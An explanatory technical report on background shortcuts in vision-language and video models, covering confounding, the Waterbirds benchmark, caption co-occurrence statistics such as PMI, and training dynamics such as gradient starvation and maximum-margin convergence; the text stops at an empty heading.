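# Background shortcuts in vision-language and video models: how co-occurrence bias arises and how it is detected

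## What a background shortcut is

Vision-language models are AI systems that relate pictures to text, and many of them answer questions about photographs and videos. Their answers sometimes come from the setting of a picture instead of the thing the question is about. Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a birthday party and asks what one guest feels. The guest sits between the balloons and the cake with wet eyes and a turned-down mouth, but the model answers "happy", which would have been right for almost any other guest. The pictures such models learn from show the same pattern. *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that party scenes in emotion data sets are mostly labelled "happy" and almost never given a negative label.

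*Core evidence* is the part of the input that makes the correct answer correct. For the guest, it is the face and posture; for a question about an action, it is the person's movement. A *background cue* is anything in the setting (the place, the decor, nearby objects) that tends to accompany an answer without making it correct, as balloons accompany happiness. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as "balloons, therefore happy", that works on data like the training data but fails when the background cue and the core evidence disagree. A *conflict case* is an image or video in which the background cue points to one answer and the core evidence to another, such as the photograph of the sad guest. *Causal-EVC* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child crying on a sunny beach. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues) describes a person holding an umbrella in visible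 sunshine, which can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy.

Nobody can tell from a photograph what a stranger truly feels, so emotion data sets record what human annotators thought the person felt. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) therefore calls the task "apparent emotion recognition". A "visibly sad" guest is one whom people would call sad based on their face and posture.

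Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut, because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, and a cue that works in one part also works in the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape.

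Geirhos and colleagues introduced the term "shortcut learning" in their 2020 article. They used it to group related failures that researchers had discussed under separate names, including "dataset bias" in machine learning and "unintended cue learning" in animal psychology.

### The common cause behind the correlation

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. In the graph for the party photograph, an arrow runs from the type of event to the setting, because a birthday brings balloons and cake. Another runs from the type of event to the guests' emotions, because birthdays make most people glad. Arrows also run from the emotion to the face and posture, and to the label that an annotator writes down. The balloons have too little effect on the emotion to need an arrow, since the sad guest would still be sad if somebody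 took them down.

Balloons and happiness go together, then, because they share a cause. A *confounder* in the strict sense is a common cause of two things, which makes them vary together although neither causes the other. Here the confounder is the event type. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (2020) uses the same structure for objects, with a toaster and a refrigerator as visible signs of an unobserved confounder, "kitchen". A photographer's choice can also do the work. Someone who sets out to make a cheerful picture picks both the decorated corner and the laughing guest. (If the photographer merely deletes the gloomy pictures afterwards, the same correlation arises by selection, which statisticians keep apart from confounding.)

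Statisticians traditionally defined a confounder as a variable, fixed before the exposure, that is associated with both the exposure and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this definition is inadequate because controlling for some such variables introduces bias instead of removing it. They propose that a confounder is a member of some minimal set of variables that removes the confounding when one controls for the whole set. The event type meets this definition because, in the graph above, balloons carry no further information about mood among pictures of the same type of event. The balloons cannot be a confounder here because they are the exposure whose effect is in question.

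Papers on image recognition often call the background itself the confounder. Ye and colleagues write of "background confounders", and *Improving Weakly-supervised Object Localization via Causal Intervention* (2021) applies the word to the water around a duck. In *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) support this usage with a graph in which the context influences both the image and the label. They justify the arrow from context to label on the grounds that a model inevitably uses the context to recognise the object, so the arrow describes what the model does rather than how labels arise in the world. In their work on emotion, Yang and colleagues instead treat the context bias of the whole data set as the confounder. They trace this bias partly to annotators guessing at feelings and partly to the rarity of unhappy pictures in pleasant places. From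 here on, this report uses "confounder" only for the common cause, such as the event type or the photographer's intention, and calls the balloons, the beach and the water background cues.

Any gains from a method called "deconfounding" may not come from adjusting for confounders. In *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models*, Cornille, Laenen and Moens (2022) examined a technique that searches image-text data for confounders among the objects and then adjusts for them. They retrained a model with the technique and a baseline without it, and found no noticeable improvement. They also had people label which objects cause the presence of which others. Models that found more of the true confounders did no better on downstream tasks.

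### Correlation, reliance and error

A correlation is a property of the data and can be established by counting. A model relies on a background cue if its answer, or the score behind the answer, depends on that cue. Showing reliance requires changing the cue, leaving the core evidence alone and recording what happens to the output. Discussions of shortcuts often conflate correlation and reliance with error, which is a property of a single answer. *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024), a test set for models that write answers, does separate correlations in the data from a model's tendency to use them. This tendency is called *co-occurrence bias* when it leads a model to answer with whatever usually appears in such a setting.

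A co-occurrence in the training data does not always make a model rely on the background, and that reliance does not always cause an error. A model trained on thousands of cheerful party pictures may still judge by the face if the faces are large and clear. Models often rely on the background without making an error, because the cue is usually right. Wang and colleagues show a classifier that correctly answers "bird" while drawing on the ground around the bird, but also answers "bird" for a bear on similar ground. An accuracy score would count the first answer as correct and would not show that the classifier used the background.

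A model can also make errors without relying on the background. It might call the sad guest happy because it mistook a grimace for a smile in a small, blurred face. One wrong answer on a conflict case is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes better evidence, using the example of a classifier that detects keyboards in pictures where a monitor nearly always stands beside them. If removing the monitor lowers the score for "keyboard", but removing the keyboard leaves it high, the classifier depends on the monitor.

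### When the setting is honest evidence

Relying on the setting is sometimes reasonable. People also use context to judge emotions, and a face alone is often too small or ambiguous to show them. The causal graph in *Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing* (2024) includes both helpful and harmful effects of context. Context supplies a useful expectation on one path, when the person's own features are indistinct, and acts directly on the answer on another, which leads a model to map dim rooms to negative emotions whoever is in them. *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (2026) also describes context as both helpful and harmful, and gives hospitals and playgrounds as examples of places that a model may associate too strongly with sadness and happiness, respectively.

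A small calculation with invented numbers shows where sound inference ends. Suppose nine in ten party guests are happy, so that the odds before anyone looks at the face are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of how often the observed expression occurs on happy people to how often it occurs on sad people. (This assumes that sad people look equally sad everywhere.)

- If the guest has turned away from the camera, the expression contributes a factor of 1. "Happy" has a probability of 90%, and it is the best answer available.
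- If the face is tearful, and such a face is fifty times as common among sad people, the odds become 9 to 50. "Happy" has a probability of about 15%. The setting still counts for something, since with even starting odds the figure would be 2%, but the face decides.

A model that answers "happy" for the tearful guest may give the face too little weight, or it may have learned the wrong starting odds. If its training pictures held 200 happy party guests for every sad one, the same tearful face would leave odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "happy", and a model that had learned its training data perfectly would still be wrong about this guest. Reliance on the background becomes a fault when it overrides visible core evidence, as it does in both cases.

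In the SpuriVerse paper, Yang and colleagues similarly describe the correlations they study as "not necessarily irrelevant" but "not generally reliable". When they trained models on examples built to defeat such cues, accuracy on ordinary images fell, by 14% for one model. Part of that loss probably occurred because the models stopped using helpful information. Some of it may only reflect that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was always wrong in the training examples.

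### Three kinds of model

The term "vision-language model" covers any model that relates images to text, but the models in the experiments produce their answers in different ways.

*Contrastive image-text models* only score how well a picture and a sentence match. The best known, OpenAI's CLIP, has an *image encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder that does the same for a sentence. In *contrastive pretraining*, the developers adjust both encoders so that each image lies closer to its own caption than to other captions. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) calls the result a shared semantic space. To classify the party guest, a user writes one sentence for each candidate answer, such as "a photo of a happy person" and "a photo of a sad person", and picks the one closest to the image. The numbers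 for the image describe the whole picture, including the balloons.

Vision-language models that write answers join an image encoder, which in many open models comes from CLIP, to a language model. The language model takes in the encoder's output together with the user's question and writes a reply word by word. A background cue can therefore influence the answer both through the encoder's representation of the image and through what the language model has learned from text about similar scenes.

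*Video-language models* extend this design to video. The system in *Causal-EVC* has a typical structure. It samples a limited number of frames from the video and divides each into patches, an encoder turns the patches into numbers, and a language model writes the description. Sampling matters for shortcuts. If a man plays the violin on a baseball field, every sampled frame shows the field, but the movement of the bow can be seen only by comparing frames.

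### Waterbirds and group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the standard toy case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs along their outlines and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all others as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). A classifier has to name the bird type. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land. The test set, which has 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), shows each bird type equally often on both backgrounds.

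Waterbirds has no confounder in the strict sense, because the researchers chose each background according to the type of bird. A model can still learn the background as a shortcut, since that requires only a correlation, whatever its cause.

Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, each a combination of answer and background. *Group accuracy* is the accuracy within one group, and *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the four. The table shows these accuracies for an imaginary classifier that uses only the background.

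| Group | Share of that bird type in training | Bird and background | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 95% | agree | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | conflict | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 95% | agree | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | conflict | 0% |

Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training data. By that measure the background-only rule scores 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

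Their real classifier was ResNet-50, an image network that picks one of two labels and handles no text. After standard training, it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, barely above that of the imaginary rule, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies waterbirds on land as the group on which standard training fails.

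A low score in one group does not by itself show that the background is the cause. Fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds, so a classifier might often misclassify them on any background. The published averages rule this out as the main explanation. Even if every remaining error in the 97.3% average fell on waterbirds on water, accuracy in that group would still be about 90%. Accuracy on waterbirds is therefore about 30 percentage points lower when the background is a forest.

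Waterbirds is still used. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on it and on a version with corrected labels. Waterbirds is a clear example because the researchers picked the cue and knew the background of every image. The image-text collections used to train vision-language models have no such record of backgrounds, and Yang and colleagues, in the SpuriVerse work, judge it impractical to annotate data on that scale for every cue that might matter.

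## How training data tie things to places

In Waterbirds, researchers chose the background for each bird. Nobody assigns backgrounds in the web collections that CLIP and similar models learn from, but certain things still tend to appear in certain places. This starts with when people choose to take photographs. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found that YFCC, a collection of pictures uploaded to Flickr, leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, probably because Flickr users mostly share personal pictures, landscapes and social events. At a birthday party, for example, people are more likely to take pictures when the guests are laughing than when somebody starts to cry.

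Photographers also tend to frame the same kind of thing in the same way. *OOWL500* (2021) notes that they photograph dogs mostly as close-ups of the face, but trees from all angles and distances. *Salient Object Detection* (2014) summarises work by Torralba and Efros, who called such habits capture bias. They also described negative set bias, a shortage of varied examples of what does not belong to a class. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of a dataset with too few pictures taken at sea of anything other than boats. A model trained on such a dataset gets little evidence that open water alone does not indicate a boat.

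Developers of class-based data sets such as ImageNet, in which each photograph carries one label from a fixed list, typically enter the class name into a search engine and keep the good results. These may not represent the whole class. A search for "camel", for example, is likely to return many photographs taken in deserts. For ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects such as chairs and teapots, paid workers instead photographed the objects against varied backgrounds. Accuracy on ObjectNet is about 40–45% lower than on ImageNet, according to *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020). The background accounts for an unknown part of that loss, because the workers also varied the viewpoint and the rotation, and many of the scenes are cluttered.

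### What captions leave out

CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels, and people write captions for readers who can see the picture. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) calls the difference between what exists and what people mention *reporting bias*. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) estimated its size from 500 photographs that annotators labelled in great detail. Each photograph contained 8.04 main objects on average, and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them.

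Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, attribute these omissions to ordinary rules of conversation, such as giving only as much information as the listener needs. Someone who posts a picture from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many spectators there are and where they are standing. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned web images, express a spatial relation shown in the image, and 0.1% express a negation.

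A brief caption doesn't specify which part of the picture its words refer to. "Birthday fun, everyone so happy!" could describe the smiles, the cake or the balloons. A caption such as "nobody at this party is smiling" would help a model tell them apart, but people rarely write one. Kamath and colleagues found that annotators made two to three times as many statements about number and position for the same photographs when given the instructions from two later projects instead of the original ones. The omissions therefore come from how people write captions rather than from what the images show.

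In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether fuller captions weaken a shortcut. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, using shades of blue for 99.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 and shades of red for 99.5% of those from 5 to 9. In the test images the colours were random. Models trained contrastively did much better on these images when the simulated training captions specified the exact digit than when they gave only its group. Specifying the exact shade made hardly any difference, so the useful detail is about the object itself rather than its background. Models trained on real photographs also did worse on altered versions of ImageNet when the researchers reduced the training captions to class labels.

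### Conditional probability and PMI

Counting can show how strongly a collection ties an answer to a setting. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs, 500 are labelled "happy" and 500 "sad". Of the 200 that show parties, annotators labelled 180 "happy" and 20 "sad".

| Invented counts | Happy | Sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Elsewhere | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

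The *conditional probability* of "happy" given a party is the share of party pictures with that label:

P(happy | party) = P(happy and party) / P(party) = 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares how often two things appear together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(happy, party) = log [ P(happy and party) / (P(happy) × P(party)) ] = log [ 0.18 / (0.5 × 0.2) ] = log 1.8 ≈ 0.59

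PMI here uses the natural logarithm. Happy party pictures are 1.8 times as common as they would be if happiness and parties were independent. A PMI of zero means that two things are independent, and a negative value means that they appear together less often than they would if they were independent, as with sadness and parties here (log 0.2 ≈ −1.61).

The conditional probability can be high even when the PMI is zero. If 900 of the 1,000 photographs had the label "happy", the conditional probability of "happy" given a party could still be 0.9, but the PMI would be log 1 = 0. Party photographs would then be no more likely than the others to have the label, so recognising a party would not help a model predict it.

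With the counts in the table, a rule that answers "happy" for every party picture is right on 180 of the 200, or 90%, and wrong on the 20 with sad guests. If the rule also answers "sad" everywhere else, it is right on 660 of the 1,000 photographs without using any faces, compared with 500 for always giving the same answer. The same arithmetic applies to actions and scenes in video and to the uneven mix of places in emotion data sets.

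### Word pairs in 400 million captions

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, examined whether such counts predict a model's errors. They took the captions of LAION-400M, 400 million image-text pairs from the web, removed function words and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. They kept the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times and computed the PMI of pairs of these words. Raw counts would have been unsuitable because two common words often appear together by chance, and because *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) had already shown that models do better on concepts that are common in their training data.

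(The formulas that Qu and Xie print divide by the number of words in the vocabulary instead of the number of captions. This shifts every PMI by the same amount, so zero no longer marks independence, but the order of the pairs stays the same.)

The first test set, GenPairs, is built from 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet class word with the word for another visible thing or property. Some of the pairs never occur together in LAION-400M. A language model wrote a one-sentence caption around each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev drew the scene. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified each image by ImageNet class. It correctly classified a loudspeaker with a cable wrapped around its base (PMI −19.1 on the paper's scale), but labelled a loudspeaker with melted butter dripping onto it (−23.8) "joystick".

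Accuracy rose almost linearly with the PMI of the key pair (r = 0.97). It was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Larger image encoders barely narrowed this gap. Across four models trained on the same data, it shrank from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also found that background errors persist in large CLIP models.

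For the second test set, ImageNet-Paste, Qu and Xie pasted a generated picture of another object onto each of many real ImageNet photographs. They placed it at a random spot and scaled it to at most 10% of the original image size. The PMI of the class and the pasted object still predicted accuracy, though less closely (r = 0.75), and the gap was 10 points.

They then tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model that writes answers and uses a CLIP encoder for images. They trained one version with the LAION-400M encoder and also tested the public version, which uses OpenAI's encoder. The questions came from VQAv2, which covers general image understanding, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. Here the PMI of an example is the average over all word pairs in the question and the correct answer. For "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman", the words are "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

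| Model and test | Correlation (r) | Accuracy gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, GenPairs, key pair | 0.97 | 14 |
| CLIP, GenPairs, average over all pairs in the caption | 0.99 | 18 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-Paste | 0.75 | 10 |
| LLaVA with LAION encoder, TextVQA | 0.70 | 15 |
| LLaVA with LAION encoder, VQAv2, open questions | 0.62 | 15 |
| LLaVA with LAION encoder, VQAv2, yes/no questions | 0.80 | 4 |
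| LLaVA with OpenAI encoder, TextVQA | 0.76 | 10 |
| LLaVA with OpenAI encoder, VQAv2, open questions | 0.73 | 13 |

LLaVA answered "yes" more often to yes/no questions whose words frequently occur together (r = 0.77). Qu and Xie conclude that it leans towards "yes" on such questions whatever the image shows. However, they measured this only on questions whose correct answer is "yes", where better recognition of familiar combinations would produce the same rise. There would be evidence of such a leaning if LLaVA also gave more false "yes" answers as PMI rose on questions whose correct answer is "no".

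### What fine-tuning on pasted objects changed

Qu and Xie also trained CLIP further on ImageNet photographs with pasted objects, and the accuracy gap on new pasted images fell from 10 points to 1. Training on unusual combinations of objects can therefore remove most of the model's dependence on the pasted object, so the dependence is not a fixed limit of the network. This fits the view that the original training data created the dependence.

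On GenPairs, however, the relation between PMI and accuracy stayed almost the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. A model that had learned to recognise objects regardless of what is next to them should have improved on both test sets. The fine-tuned CLIP may have learned only to ignore small pasted patches. Qu and Xie suggest that the two test sets measure different aspects of the model, both of which depend on co-occurrence. Part of the gap on GenPairs may also come from the generated pictures rather than from CLIP.

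### How far the word counts explain the errors

Image generators also learn from web data and struggle with things that are rare in it. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* shows Stable Diffusion models failing to draw uncommon things such as an ocarina. Flux may likewise draw a loudspeaker less recognisably when it also has to draw butter. Even when the generator draws a rare pair well, the pairing can force an odd composition, such as a seashell on a corral fence, that changes the core evidence along with its surroundings. Qu and Xie acknowledge that the generator may do worse on uncommon prompts.

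Much of this objection does not apply to ImageNet-Paste, because the generator never had to combine the two objects. The object that CLIP has to name comes from a real photograph, and the generator drew the other object alone on a white background. The 10-point gap on these images is therefore better evidence than the 14-point gap on GenPairs. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* used unedited photographs of equal numbers of women and men to measure how accurately CLIP names a person's gender next to various objects. The difference in accuracy between the genders followed the PMI of each gender with the object.

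Caption words are an imperfect measure of what an image contains. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* found that the caption and image had no concept in common in 5.31% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36.48% in YFCC-15M. The LAION-400M figure is low, but a pair needs only one shared concept to count as matched, so a caption that mentions the birthday and omits the balloons would pass. Word counts are probably least reliable for background cues, which people tend to leave out of captions, so Qu and Xie's PMI may miss some of the strongest ties between things and places.

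The correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 must describe averages over groups of images with similar PMI, because CLIP's answer for a single image is either right or wrong. If accuracy rose steadily from about 33% at the lowest PMI values to about 47% at the highest, the correlation across single images would be below 0.1. PMI therefore predicts the average accuracy for a kind of pair very well, but it is a poor predictor of whether CLIP will get a particular image right.

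Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of CLIP in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They selected real photographs whose combination of objects never occurred in a model's training data, although each object did. CLIP found the photograph that belonged to a caption about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Its success on single examples depended on how common the individual objects were in that data.

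The two studies set CLIP different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Wiedemer and colleagues gave it captions that could name several of the objects, so recognising any of them helped. In GenPairs, the correct answer depends on only one object, and the other can mislead the model. Wiedemer and colleagues also define a new combination by the whole set of objects in a photograph, so a picture of a dog, a ball and a piano would count as new even if dogs and balls often appeared together in training.

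The LLaVA results are harder to attribute to CLIP's training data, because a language model can guess many answers from the words alone. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced images with noise, and models still answered more than 95% of the benchmark's ordinary questions correctly on average. Their accuracy was significantly lower on questions about anomalous scenes. Qu and Xie found that PMI computed from LAION-400M predicts errors almost equally well for the version of LLaVA with OpenAI's encoder, and they infer that web collections have similar statistics. But both versions contain the same kind of language model, which could produce the same pattern on its own.

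### Retraining with different pairings

A more direct test of the cause is to change what occurs together in the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) did this with a small network and coloured digits, varying how often each class of digits had its usual colour. When that share was 99.5% or 100%, worst-group accuracy was zero. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) also found that worst-group accuracy drops as the correlation in the training data gets stronger. These experiments show that co-occurrence can cause a shortcut, although in classifiers far simpler than CLIP.

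Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks from scratch to name two properties of simple, mostly synthetic images, such as shape and colour, and varied how many of the possible pairings appeared in training. In a basic version with three values for each property, the networks were almost perfect on pairings they had seen, but accuracy at naming handwritten digits fell by about 78% on unseen pairings. Once training covered more than three quarters of the possible pairings, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the data sets.

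Drops of 60–80% remained with four times as many images of the same pairings. Each shape in that test came in only one colour, so the network could not have learned from any number of these images whether a label referred to the shape or the colour. Web collections are less extreme, but Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible adjective–noun combinations, such as "melted apple", are rare or missing in LAION-400M. Likewise, more photographs of laughing party guests would do little to help a model separate the smile from the balloons, whereas photographs of sad guests would help.

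*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead changed the later training of models that write answers. In one variant, the researchers trained the models to keep recognising an object shown without its background and to stop reporting it when only the background was left. The models then mentioned fewer objects that were not in the picture. This suggests that further training can weaken the tie between object and place, but it does not show where the tie came from.

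Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, retrained CLIP itself, varying drawing style as the visual cue. They added sketches of some classes to a training set of photographs and tested the model on sketches of other classes. Accuracy was 19.2%, no better than the 19.5% they obtained without any sketches. They suspected that CLIP had learned to treat every sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. To check, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of things that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 27.1%. In a training set that also contained clip art, paintings and other styles, the same replacement raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.9%. The new sketches came from a different collection, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the result is good evidence that training CLIP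 on images and captions can turn a visual cue into a shortcut when it accompanies only some of the answers.

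## Why training settles on the background

Co-occurrence in the training data makes a shortcut possible, but it does not explain why a model uses the shortcut when the picture also contains better evidence. In most party photographs, the face is also evidence for the right answer, and it is more reliable than the balloons. The explanation lies in how training adjusts a model, and a two-feature classifier is enough to show most of it.

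### One step of training

Suppose a classifier has to label guests "happy" or "sad" from two numbers. The core feature, which describes the face, is +a for a happy guest and −a for a sad one, so it always matches the label. The background feature is +b for a decorated room and −b for a bare one, and it matches the label with probability p. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts "happy" if the sum is positive.

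The *margin* of an example is this sum, with the sign reversed for sad guests, so that a positive margin always means a right answer:

common case (face and room agree): margin = a·w_core + b·w_back

conflict case (face and room disagree): margin = a·w_core − b·w_back

Training lowers the average *logistic loss*, log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is large for a confident mistake and close to zero for a confident right answer. The usual method, *gradient descent*, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each example's contribution to a step is scaled by 1/(1 + e^margin), which is near 1 for a confident mistake, ½ at a margin of zero and near 0 for a confident right answer.

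If both weights start at zero, every example pulls with the same force. All of them pull the core weight up. The common cases, a share p of the data, also pull the background weight up, but the conflict cases pull it down:

first change in w_core ∝ a

first change in w_back ∝ pb − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, identified this step as the point where gradient descent picks up the correlation. With a = 1, b = 3 and p = 0.95, the weights on the face and the background are in the ratio 1 to 2.7. A common case then has a margin of 1 + 8.1 = 9.1, and a conflict case has a margin of 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 (both in units that depend on the step size). The classifier therefore gets the sad guest among the balloons wrong, although the face alone would have given the right answer in every case.

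### Strong cues and frequent cues

The strength of the background feature, b, affects the classifier's output in two ways, because it raises both the weight and the number that the weight multiplies. After one training step, the classifier gets conflict cases wrong whenever (2p − 1)b² is greater than a², where p is how often the background is right and a is the strength of the face feature. With a = 1, a background as strong as the face (b = 1) does not cause these errors even if it is right 95% of the time, since the conflict margin is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A background three times as strong as the face (b = 3) causes them even if it is right only 60% of the time, since the margin is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Counts such as PMI do not measure b, which represents how easily a model can extract the cue.

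In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how reliably a feature indicates the label (predictivity) and how easily a network can extract it (availability). In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the label. When both colours were equally reliable, an image network relied more on the larger shape. When they made the circle larger but its colour less reliable, the network still relied more on the circle. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, so size alone may give it an advantage.

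Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird was a 99% reliable guide to the label and the background's reliability varied. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for a statistically ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out its colour. None of these changes affects how often water accompanies waterbirds, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

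*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a counterpart of the one-step result for a simplified theory of very wide neural networks. The condition has the same form as the inequality above, with general feature strengths in place of a² and b². When it holds, the expected margin on conflict cases is negative early in training, so the network does worse on them than if it had learned nothing. Fazla and Hashemi also trained an ordinary image network on Waterbirds and periodically gave it the birds and the backgrounds separately. Its response to the backgrounds settled much faster than its response to the birds.

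### Gradient starvation

After the first step, the examples no longer influence the weight updates equally. The table shows how the two-feature classifier changes during training, using the same numbers and a step size of 0.01.

| Steps (approx.) | Core weight | Background weight | Margin, common case | Margin, conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 2.2 | −1.6 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 3.0 | −1.7 |
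| 2,330 | 1.85 | 0.62 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

After 140 steps, the classifier gives common cases a 90% probability of the correct label. By step 500, each common case contributes less than a tenth of its original gradient. Each conflict case still contributes a large gradient, but these cases make up only 5% of the data, so the total gradient on the core weight has dropped from 0.5 to less than 0.09. The classifier starts to label conflict cases correctly only after about 2,330 steps. Without the background feature, the core weight would have reached the same value after about 720 steps.

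The general name for this effect is *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) broadened it to cover strong and weak features. Under its definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two features when they differ in strength and their learning is linked.

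One of its experiments used points in a plane, divided into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical directions. A slight shift of the points then opened a narrow gap between the classes. After this change, the network used only the horizontal direction, even with longer training.

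Another experiment used coloured digits, with the colour matching the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the common cases from losing nearly all their influence on training, raised accuracy to 68.4%. The penalised network had still learned the colour, because it did just as badly as the standard one on blank images that showed only colour, but it had learned the shapes as well.

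This supports starvation as a cause, but the experiment's design makes it hard to tell how much of the failure starvation explains. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour predicted the label better in training, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it. The researchers also used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty.

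### The maximum-margin solution

In the two-feature model the errors on conflict cases are temporary. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the direction of the *maximum-margin solution*. This is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Here that means:

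a·w_core + b·w_back ≥ 1 (common cases)

a·w_core − b·w_back ≥ 1 (conflict cases)

Adding the two lines gives a·w_core ≥ 1, so the core weight must be at least 1/a whatever the background weight is. A nonzero background weight only makes the total larger, so the solution is w_core = 1/a and w_back = 0. This holds for any nonzero share of conflict cases. If there are no conflict cases, the second condition disappears. The smallest weights are then 0.1 for the core and 0.3 for the background, and a new conflict case has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

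Nagarajan and colleagues found this result puzzling because trained classifiers still use the ground in practice. They should end up ignoring it, since shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel and most collections contain a few cows on sand. Part of the explanation is that training stops too early. In the two-feature model, the background's contribution to the margin levels off at about 1.5, while the face's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps, the background still contributes about 18% as much as the face.

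To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced data set in which each image appeared once with a matching cue and once with a conflicting one. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue. The gain in worst-group accuracy from longer training on Waterbirds also fits this explanation.

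### Memorised exceptions

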